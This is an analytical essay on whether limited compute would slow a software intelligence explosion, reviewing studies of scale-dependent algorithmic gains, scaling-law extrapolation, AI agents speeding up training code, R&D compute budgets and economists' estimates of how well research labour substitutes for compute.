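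Much of the earlier work treated the efficiency gain from a new method as a constant factor. Gundlach and colleagues let the gain depend on the size of the run, so a method can make training 2 times as efficient in a small run and 50 times as efficient in a large one.

Researchers tested a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced newer components with older ones, retuned the learning rate each time, and compared how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

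| Older choice | Newer choice | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | AdamW optimiser | 1.87 times |
| Rescaling a layer's numbers after its main calculation | Rescaling them before it | 1.87 times |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word positions | Rotary encoding | 1.44 times |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Less than 1.05 times |

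Even these modest gains don't simply multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, rather than the 3.43 expected from the separate results. An old component apparently works less well in a modern model than with the parts it was designed for.

The full modern transformer needed 6.28 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced after 2017. The researchers added estimates from other papers for changes they hadn't tested: expert layers (2 times), better data (3 times) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6 times). Multiplying all four factors gives about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

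### Gains that grow with the run

To find the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million, each at eight widths. At a loss of 4.4, which takes more training to reach, the transformer's advantage had grown from 6.28 times to 26 times. By contrast, the modern transformer's small lead over a version with four older components hardly changed with scale.

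They found a second scale-dependent gain by calculation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on a bigger model and relatively little on more data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with the Chinchilla rule, which increases model size and data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at around 10^20 operations, but beyond that, following the older one wastes more and more compute.

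The researchers then extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a frontier run in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers increases efficiency by a factor of 725, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 6,930. The two scale-dependent changes account for 89% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360 and the scale-dependent share to 88%, which doesn't change the main finding.

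Cunningham and colleagues summarise these results as algorithmic progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues don't state either rate. They put the small-scale gain somewhat below a hundredfold over the 11 years, and a hundredfold gain would be 1.5 times a year. But the frontier rate of 2.5 matches the 22,000-fold estimate they were trying to explain, while their own is 2.2 times a year, or 2.1 in the revised version.

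Annual rates also make the progress look steadier than it was. According to Gundlach and colleagues, if a developer had trained ever larger transformers without changing the recipe, the efficiency gain would have grown by 63% a year measured against an LSTM, but not at all measured against an ordinary transformer. Some gains that seem to come from a series of new ideas may therefore come from using one old idea, the transformer, in larger runs.

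### Learning from a large run and benefiting from one

These results support the bottleneck-shift view because a small experiment can badly understate an idea's value. A researcher who compared the two architectures only at 10^15 operations would have seen a sixfold gain and no sign of the hundredfold gains at larger scales. A new method could even do worse than the old one at small scale but better at large scale, and a developer who screens ideas with small experiments would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use.

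Small runs can also make a method look better than it is at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the paper *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering the training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, a developer relying on small experiments would wrongly choose to filter the data for a large run, and running those experiments faster would not correct the mistake.

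But small runs would have been enough to show that the transformer was better. It was already six times as efficient in the smallest comparison, and a second test at a slightly larger scale would have shown the advantage growing. Developers did need large runs to get most of the later gain.

The study's own method also counts against its more pessimistic reading. Its largest run, with 29 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter, took about 2 × 10^17 operations. The 2023 frontier run in the calculation is 65,000 times larger, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 2.5 billion times larger. The 725-fold figure is therefore a forecast from tiny runs, and we can trust it only if small runs can reveal a great deal about large ones. Otherwise, we can't be sure that the gains depended so strongly on scale.

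There are specific reasons to doubt the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. They acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap with transformers or change how it grows, and researchers have done far less work on scaling LSTMs. They also tested most of the newer components for scale effects only as a group. Their constant factor of 2 for expert layers may be too low, since Forethought cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Both papers find that the gain grows with compute, but at different rates.

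Even if researchers can foresee a scale-dependent gain, they need large runs to get it. Using the paper's original figures, Forethought reports that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. (The paper's text gives a gain of only 20-fold at that scale, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gap in its smaller runs.) In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so this suggests progress would be slower than the historical trend.

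Forethought points out that the same evidence could also raise our estimate of future progress. If each level of compute makes a new set of improvements possible, the past is a poor guide to how many remain at today's scale, and there could be far more than before. Experiments on two old architectures can't show which effect is larger.

### How to extrapolate from small runs

Developers already use small runs to predict large ones, through formulas called scaling laws. The Kaplan and Hoffmann papers are the classic examples for language models, and Cunningham and colleagues still treat Hoffmann's version as the basic model of pretraining. A simple form is

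loss = E + k × C^(−b)

C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however long the model trains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants k and b describe how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it falls.

To fit the formula, the developer trains models of several sizes, records the lowest loss any of them reached at each amount of compute, and subtracts an estimate of E. The remaining loss should form a straight line with slope −b when plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The developer extends that line to the frontier run, ideally after checking that it correctly predicts a medium-sized run left out of the fit.

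The example below uses hypothetical losses, but its values of E (1.9) and b (0.094) are those Gundlach and colleagues report for their transformers.

| Training compute | Loss | Loss minus 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.64 | 2.74 |
| 10^17 | 4.11 | 2.21 |
| 10^18 | 3.68 | 1.78 |
| 10^23 (predicted) | 2.50 | 0.60 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value in the last column by 10^(−0.094), or about 0.805. Five more tenfold increases reduce the value from 1.78 to 0.60, and adding back 1.9 gives a predicted loss of 2.50.

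This prediction is less precise than it looks. If the irreducible loss is really 1.8, the same three runs still fall almost exactly on a straight line, but its slope is slightly shallower and the predicted loss is 2.47 instead of 2.50. The difference is little more than 1%, but on the original curve, a developer would need nearly twice the compute to get from 2.50 to 2.47. An error of a few hundredths in the predicted loss could therefore be as large, in terms of compute, as the gain from the best single component in the earlier table.

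An error in the estimated slope has a larger effect the further the forecast extrapolates. If the true b is 5% smaller than the estimate, a run 100,000 times larger than the tests does only as well as the forecast for a run with 1.8 times less compute. The factor is 1.4 for a run 1,000 times larger and 1.26 for one 100 times larger. Bigger tests therefore make the forecast more accurate, but they don't need to be at frontier scale. Three tests at a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of a frontier run's compute together use about 1.1% as much compute as that run. A cluster that needs 100 days for the frontier run could finish all three in little more than a day at the same utilisation.

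Choosing between two recipes is easier than predicting an exact loss, because some of the errors affect both recipes. If their lines are parallel on a log-log plot of loss against compute, the gain is the same at every scale and a small test is enough. But if a new recipe is 1.2 times as efficient in the test and its slope is 5% shallower than the old one's, the lines cross at about 32 times the test's compute, and the new recipe performs worse beyond that point. Researchers need repeated runs over a wide range of sizes to detect such a small difference in slope. AI can help by making the small runs cheap.

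Kaplan's advice on model size and data, a serious early failure of scaling laws, was extrapolated from smaller runs. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the models, the omission of some of their parameters from the count, and a warm-up period of fixed length. The first cause supports the bottleneck-shift view, but the other two were errors of method that better researchers could have avoided without larger runs. The mistake was hard to see because Kaplan's rule and the corrected one perform about equally well in the range Kaplan tested.

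OpenAI used the same method to forecast GPT-4's loss successfully from much smaller models. Published successes probably overstate how reliable the method is, since companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts. Developers also can't rely on a slope from someone else's paper. Hoffmann and colleagues found a b of 0.154, while Gundlach and colleagues, who used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, found 0.094. A developer who changes either may have to fit the line again.

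### From loss to useful abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, researchers wouldn't know what a model will be able to do. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss after pretraining but greatly in ability. Loss is also a poor way to compare recipes that use different training data or tokens, so Gundlach and colleagues left those changes out of their experiments.

Broad averages of ability rise fairly smoothly with training compute. Drawing on Epoch AI's work, Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points and a doubling adds about 4.5. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two in compute would then be wrong by about 4.5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. They caution that better algorithms may not raise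 ability in the same way as more compute if the gains from those algorithms depend on scale.

Individual abilities are harder to forecast than average performance. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. A small model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A developer who measures only completed tasks sees almost no successes in the small models and has no trend to extrapolate. Measuring individual steps avoids this problem, but only if the developer knows which steps matter.

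RL faces a similar problem, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought notes that RL on small models levels off at much lower performance than RL on larger models with more pretraining. It thinks gains from RL probably depend on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence and no formula like the one for pretraining loss. A clean experiment would be difficult because the result also depends on every earlier choice about data and pretraining. In addition, much of RL's value probably lies in how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

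Cunningham and colleagues say that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished. Developers may have good ones, but outsiders can't check whether a frontier RL run is as predictable as pretraining. This is a large gap in the case for replacing big runs with small ones, because so much recent progress came from the training done after pretraining.

Developers can try a new RL method in a short run on a large model they have already pretrained, which avoids both the weakness of small models and months of new pretraining. They still have to extrapolate from a short RL run to a long one. If a method works only on a better base model than any they have, they must wait for the next pretraining run to finish.

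### AI agents on small training jobs

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, according to a company post that the website PulseAugur reproduces. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. (The post dates the first result to May 2024, a year before Opus 4 came out.)

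The post describes the trained model as small but doesn't give its size or the number of operations. If a person can quadruple the speed within a working day, each run presumably takes minutes at most. The AI can therefore test many changes, seeing each result before trying the next, which nobody can do with a three-month run.

The test gives no reason to expect a 52-fold speedup in a frontier run, which would shorten a 100-day run to less than two days. The possible speedup depends on how slow the code was at first, and faster execution can speed up a frontier run at 40% utilisation by at most 2.5 times. The test's single score doesn't separate faster execution from savings in arithmetic, or measure whether the changes would still help a larger model. A small job is also unlikely to test how thousands of chips exchange data.

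The size of the gain seems to depend a lot on the starting point. On the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already optimised heavily, Prime Intellect's agents gained only 2%, measured in training steps rather than time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI systems speed up AI development, and uses evidence from inside the company instead. The training-code task also comes from inside a company, but it has the same limitation as a public benchmark because it measures one well-defined job with a quick, clear score.

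When a large run goes wrong, its developer needs debugging more than further optimisation, but AI models have done better at optimisation in tests. Cunningham and colleagues summarise results that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

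Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, where checking takes many more. If they are right, AI agents would make the fastest progress on the changes that least need a large training run.

AI could also reduce the need for large runs by better judging which experiments are worth doing. In another test that PulseAugur reproduces, Anthropic took research sessions in which a person had made a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview improved on the person's choice 64% of the time, up from 22% for models in 2024. Because Anthropic chose sessions in which the person had gone wrong, this doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. It also doesn't show whether the model could have predicted the result of a large run.

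A more useful test would be to train models at several larger scales, with and without the changes that an AI agent found on a small job. If the gain stayed the same from 10^17 to 10^21 operations, a developer would have good reason to use the changes in a frontier run without another large test. If the gain shrank steadily, the developer could estimate at what scale it would disappear. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for measurements of this kind, with estimates of algorithmic efficiency at more than one scale.

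## Spending data and estimates of substitution

If researchers can't fully trust small experiments, they also need larger ones, which are expensive. Developers' budgets therefore give some evidence of how much compute research needs beyond the frontier training run. Economists have also used budgets to estimate whether more researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute.

### Where research compute goes

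Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. Press reports of documents shown to investors listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years' accounts. Epoch assumes it was spread over two years, which puts research spending for 2024 at $2 billion. It adds the training and research figures together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated them. The final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the following year, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost only about $500 million.

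Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They converted the training compute of each company's models into dollars, using assumed ranges for chip prices and utilisation, and compared the total with the company's R&D compute spending over 12 months. The estimated share spent on final runs is higher for MiniMax than for Z.ai, but about 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

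Open projects can count chip-hours directly. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that the OLMo 3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, took 8.34 million chip-hours. Development, meaning experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings, used 6.85 million of these, or 82%, compared with about half in earlier OLMo work. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages. A project that only pretrains a model has one main development cycle, while OLMo 3 had at least six. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours for pretraining but over 91% for every post-training stage.

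*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives an even lower share of compute for the final training of Moshi, a speech model. Failed experiments used 10% of the project's compute, and debugging runs used almost as much as the final training.

| Developer or project | What the estimate counts | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Spending | 12.3% |
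| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Spending | 22.6% |
| OLMo 3 | Chip-hours | 17.8% |
| Moshi | Compute | Under 4% |

Final runs take a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for experiments often sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. If OpenAI's other work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the operations.

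### What budget shares leave open

A small share for final runs could mean that developers do most of their research in small experiments, but it could also mean that they run many large tests. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other R&D compute could have paid for 11 more runs of that size, 1,100 tests at 1% of it, or 11,000 tests at 0.1%, though OpenAI also spent some of that money on synthetic data and other work. OpenAI's $3 billion for "training" is six times Epoch's estimate for the final runs, so some of the rest may have gone to sizeable training runs, but we can't be sure without knowing how OpenAI defines the category.

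A training run's share of compute can also differ from its share of calendar time. GPT-4.5's final run used about 8% of the year's R&D compute budget, but Epoch estimates that it lasted between 90 and 165 days, a quarter to nearly half of a year. Compute measured in chip-hours also includes time when chips sit idle. Morrison and colleagues found that in OLMo 3's RL runs, the chips that update the model spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for other chips to generate attempts. Adding more of the waiting chips wouldn't have made the runs faster.

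The same figures give an estimate of how much faster a developer could finish the frontier run by moving chips to it from experiments. If OpenAI spent evenly through the year, GPT-4.5 used about a quarter of the company's R&D compute during the months it was training. Using all of that compute would have made the run at most about four times faster, cutting it from four months to one with perfect scaling, but OpenAI would have had to stop all its other experiments for that month. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can therefore speed up a run this way only by delaying other work.

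The shares also change over time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was due to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so the largest run's share probably fell that year. Epoch expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, which fits OpenAI's description of Astra's run as its largest so far. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

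### A production function for research

Whether extra researchers can replace experiments depends on how well research labour substitutes for compute. Economists describe this with a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common choice is the one with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually limits progress however much labour is added.

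If both inputs have equal weight and compute stays at 1 while labour grows, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, so Y approaches a limit of 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.5, the limit is 0.5^(−2) = 4, so progress can become at most four times faster.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
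| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Ten times as much labour makes progress about two to three times faster in every row, so modest changes in the number of researchers provide little evidence about ρ. The rows differ greatly only when labour grows at least a thousandfold.

Epoch researchers who argued that compute would stop a software intelligence explosion used ρ = −0.4, an estimate from a study of American factories. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies that the maximum pace of AI research is between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

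The equation doesn't include the length of a training run. A chip-year counts the same whether one chip works for a year or 365 chips work for a day. Any delay from long sequential runs would therefore add to the limits in the table.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They put the CES function into Jones's equation for software progress and worked out when progress would explode on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and compute are substitutes (σ > 1), progress explodes when r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because only the labour part of research effort can grow. If labour and compute are complements (σ < 1), progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since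 human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. With a CES function, the relationship is

ln(research compute ÷ researchers) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

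Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (The years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.) Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who don't do research. Wages come from DeepMind's financial statements and OpenAI's early financial statements. For the remaining years and companies, they come from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu measured the price of compute as the rental price of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for speed. Training compute comes from Epoch's database of models.

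Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year. They took this ratio from OpenAI's reported 2024 budget of $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training. But they applied it to the compute used for known models, which by Epoch's estimate accounts for only about a sixth of the $3 billion. If final runs are a tenth of R&D compute, the rest of that compute is nine times as large as the final runs, rather than a third as large. This error can bias the estimate if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed the same, because the constant in the equation would then absorb it.

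The first version of the equation gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use six times as much compute per researcher. Spending on compute triples relative to spending on wages, which suggests that companies are willing to use much more compute relative to labour in research.

### Counting near-frontier experiments

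The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which need more compute as the frontier run grows. Whitfill and Wu define this number as

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x depends on how small an informative test can be. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from a thousandth of a frontier run's compute, x is 1,000.

The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labour and experiments would be perfect complements, and extra researchers would be useless without extra near-frontier experiments.

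The same spending can support both conclusions. Suppose again that the price of compute halves and compute per researcher rises sixfold, but the frontier run also grows sixfold. A test at 1% of the frontier run now needs six times as many operations at half the price each, so it costs three times as much as before, and each researcher has enough compute for the same number of such tests. Companies bought much more compute per researcher when its price fell, but they also kept buying the same number of tests per researcher when the price of a test tripled, as if their researchers couldn't do without them.

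Better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments under this definition. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, effective compute doubles for both research and the frontier run, so the ratio between them stays the same. AI can still raise E by improving x. If AI researchers learn to extrapolate from tests a tenth the size, the same chips can run ten times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so their estimate doesn't account for this.

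Uncertainty in the data doesn't explain the difference between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors that allow for their guesses about the data. Approximate 95% intervals based on those errors run from 1.3 to 3.9 in the first version and from −0.9 to 0.7 in the second. Neither interval contains 1, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on which equation is right.

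Whitfill and Wu see a reason to prefer the second version. If only raw compute mattered, including the size of the frontier run in the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed drastically. However, the second version relies more on the assumed ratio of one-third. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company has had the same number of near-frontier experiments per frontier run in every year. σ can then be estimated only from how staff numbers moved with relative prices, given the amount of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that the result "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, now call the findings inconclusive.

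The data also don't cover AI researchers that are smarter or faster than people. Whitfill and Wu count every employee as equally productive, and no company in their sample could hire staff who think 50 times faster than a person.

### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Davidson argues in the Forethought note that estimates from the rest of the economy exaggerate how much compute will limit AI research. The factory studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion could increase AI labour by several orders of magnitude. They also mostly measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

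Researchers' quality matters as well, but estimates based on the number of workers leave it out. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six.

He also finds the limits in the table too low to believe. With abundant labour, a developer could optimise all its code, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and do more at small scale. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and doubts anything below 30, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

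Davidson also argues that AI research needs only one successful route. If experiments become the constraint, developers might improve scaffolding or training data instead, and can put their effort into whichever route makes best use of AI labour. A CES function with complements leaves out this flexibility because it treats research like a production line that stops when one input runs out. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. He expects compute limits to have little effect early in an intelligence explosion and possibly a large effect later.

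The history of AI gives some evidence that labour and raw compute are not strong complements. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude, far more than the number of researchers. If the two were strong complements, a shortage of researchers should have made much of the extra compute useless, and companies would have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper. Neither happened. This agrees with Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, but it is weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, whose number hasn't grown in the same way.

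### Hundreds of tests at 0.1% of the frontier

Davidson gives two replies to the argument that researchers need near-frontier experiments. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of a frontier run, which is the same as raising x. Second, he objects that the argument wrongly implies that algorithmic progress should have slowed down. By his account, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago.

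Critics reply that the relevant count is the number of near-frontier experiments at each leading developer, not the world total. That number can stay the same as budgets grow. A developer that once spent $1 million on each model might have put half of it into 500 tests at $1,000 each, or 0.1% of the budget per test. With $100 million for each model, it can still put half into 500 tests, now at $100,000 each. Steady progress is therefore compatible with those experiments being essential.

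Davidson suspects that frontier runs also grew faster than developers' own compute, but he isn't confident. OpenAI's recent spending suggests otherwise. Between 2024 and 2025, its R&D budget nearly doubled while its flagship run shrank, so it could afford more tests at any given fraction of that run's size.

The historical record is a poor test of ρ. Davidson guesses that the effective supply of research labour, allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits, rose only about tenfold in a decade. In the table, a tenfold increase speeds up progress 2.4 times if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times if ρ is 0. Nobody measures algorithmic progress accurately enough to detect this difference. In a software intelligence explosion, however, the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold while the number of near-frontier experiments stayed fixed, and ρ would then matter a great deal.

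Developers still use transformers and expert layers, which researchers first tested on much smaller models than today's. This is also an objection to the claim that only tests near the frontier are informative, since most of what researchers learned from those older models should then be useless today. Supporters of the claim can answer that old improvements keep working, but that finding each new one takes bigger experiments. Researchers could hardly have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on systems like GPT-2, which were too weak to show whether such methods worked.

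### Holding the frontier fixed

Algorithmic efficiency cancels out only if developers keep using it to train better models. A developer could instead aim for the same level of capability each time and use less compute to reach it. When efficiency doubles, the frontier run then needs half as much compute, and so does an experiment sized at a given fraction of that run. The same chips can therefore run twice as many near-frontier experiments.

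Efficiency gains could remove the bottleneck even if labour and experiments are perfect complements. Doubling efficiency would let the developer run twice as many experiments and, if the finished models also need half as much compute to run, twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, because both inputs have doubled, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1. If the two kinds of efficiency improve at different speeds, the slower one sets the limit. That could happen because experiments mostly involve training, while AI researchers mostly need inference.

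The same strategy shortens the frontier run. A developer that could afford a run of 10^28 operations might aim for 10^25 instead. The smaller run would take about three days on the 100,000 hypothetical chips from the earlier examples.

The strategy reduces training compute a thousandfold. If efficiency tripled each year, the developer would need 6.3 years to make up for that reduction, or less than eight months if the strategy made software progress ten times faster. But the strategy works only if research is much faster at the smaller scale and its results still hold when the developer scales up again. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that some of the largest gains depend on scale gives reason for doubt, and smaller models may be too weak for some kinds of research.

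Competition makes it even harder to hold the frontier fixed, because the developer would have to either sell models no better than its current ones or keep doing separate large runs for its customers. It would also gain more AI researchers, but not smarter ones. Supporters see this as a temporary phase, after which the developer would use its efficient algorithms and huge AI workforce to train a much larger model. That training run would take as long as an ordinary frontier run, but the developer might need only one instead of one per generation.

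### SlowCorp

A thought experiment that doesn't use a production function compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of time and labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | A mix, as at today's frontier companies | Equal to the world's best 100 |
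| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a hypothetical future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people, so a calendar year feels like 50 years to them and the chips seem 50 times slower.

Most people intuitively expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp, because 800 average researchers can't make good use of 500 million chips in a week. The argument's proponents guess that NormalCorp would match all of SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp adds at least as much labour as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp should therefore be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, unless today's companies happen to be at the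 exact point where extra labour stops helping. The proponents' best guess is about 20 times faster.

The symmetry between the two steps is an assumption, and it does not hold in a CES function where labour and compute are complements. Counting both staff and time, SlowCorp has 1/250 as much labour as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, NormalCorp achieves 57 times as much as SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp achieves only five times as much as NormalCorp. Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can therefore agree that SlowCorp would get very little done and still expect little gain from AutomatedCorp.

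If today's companies are near the turning point, their spending choices would explain why, since a company with far too little staff or far too few chips would spend more on whichever it lacked. Proponents reply that the ratio of compute to labour has already changed enormously since 2012 without either becoming useless. This reply raises again the disagreement about whether to count compute or near-frontier experiments.

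Another objection is that SlowCorp would struggle mainly because companies have organised their research around months-long projects. If AI researchers had always had only a week for each project, they would have built more parallel training methods and automated much of the routine work. A SlowCorp that had adapted in this way might do much better, which would weaken the case for a large gain from automation.

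The SlowCorp thought experiment has a bigger gap when applied to training time. An ordinary pretraining run doesn't fit into SlowCorp's week, so the proponents ask readers to ignore how well runs can be spread over more chips and any other difference in sequential computing. But a three-month run would feel like 12.5 years to AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people. Even if SlowCorp shows that abundant labour makes good use of a fixed amount of compute, it leaves out the wait for large runs.

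### Returns to research when compute stops growing

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, use the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. They recognise that this misses the compute that researchers used, so they also made an estimate from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. In logarithmic rates per year, its compute grew by about 1.3, its staff by 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on how OpenAI divided its research spending between compute and salaries. The growth in research effort is then

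(0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) = 1.15

and r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or just under 1.

Both methods cover a period in which labour and compute grew together, but in a software intelligence explosion only labour would grow. If σ is 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by a third of a percent. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which lowers the paper-based estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6 and the OpenAI estimate to about 0.3. At those values, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

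Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r, 1.2, also allows for fixed compute, but it stays above 1 because they count gains in capability and post-training as well as training efficiency. Much of the disagreement over r is therefore about what counts as software progress.

The figures for research inputs and outputs are weak too. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities and other companies, but OpenAI's budget doesn't include the research that produced them. If that outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so did total inputs, and the true r is higher than estimated. For algorithmic efficiency, Ho and Whitfill have only an average growth rate, so they must assume steady progress. The main problem is that the record contains no period when research labour grew quickly and compute didn't, and better statistics can't fully solve this.

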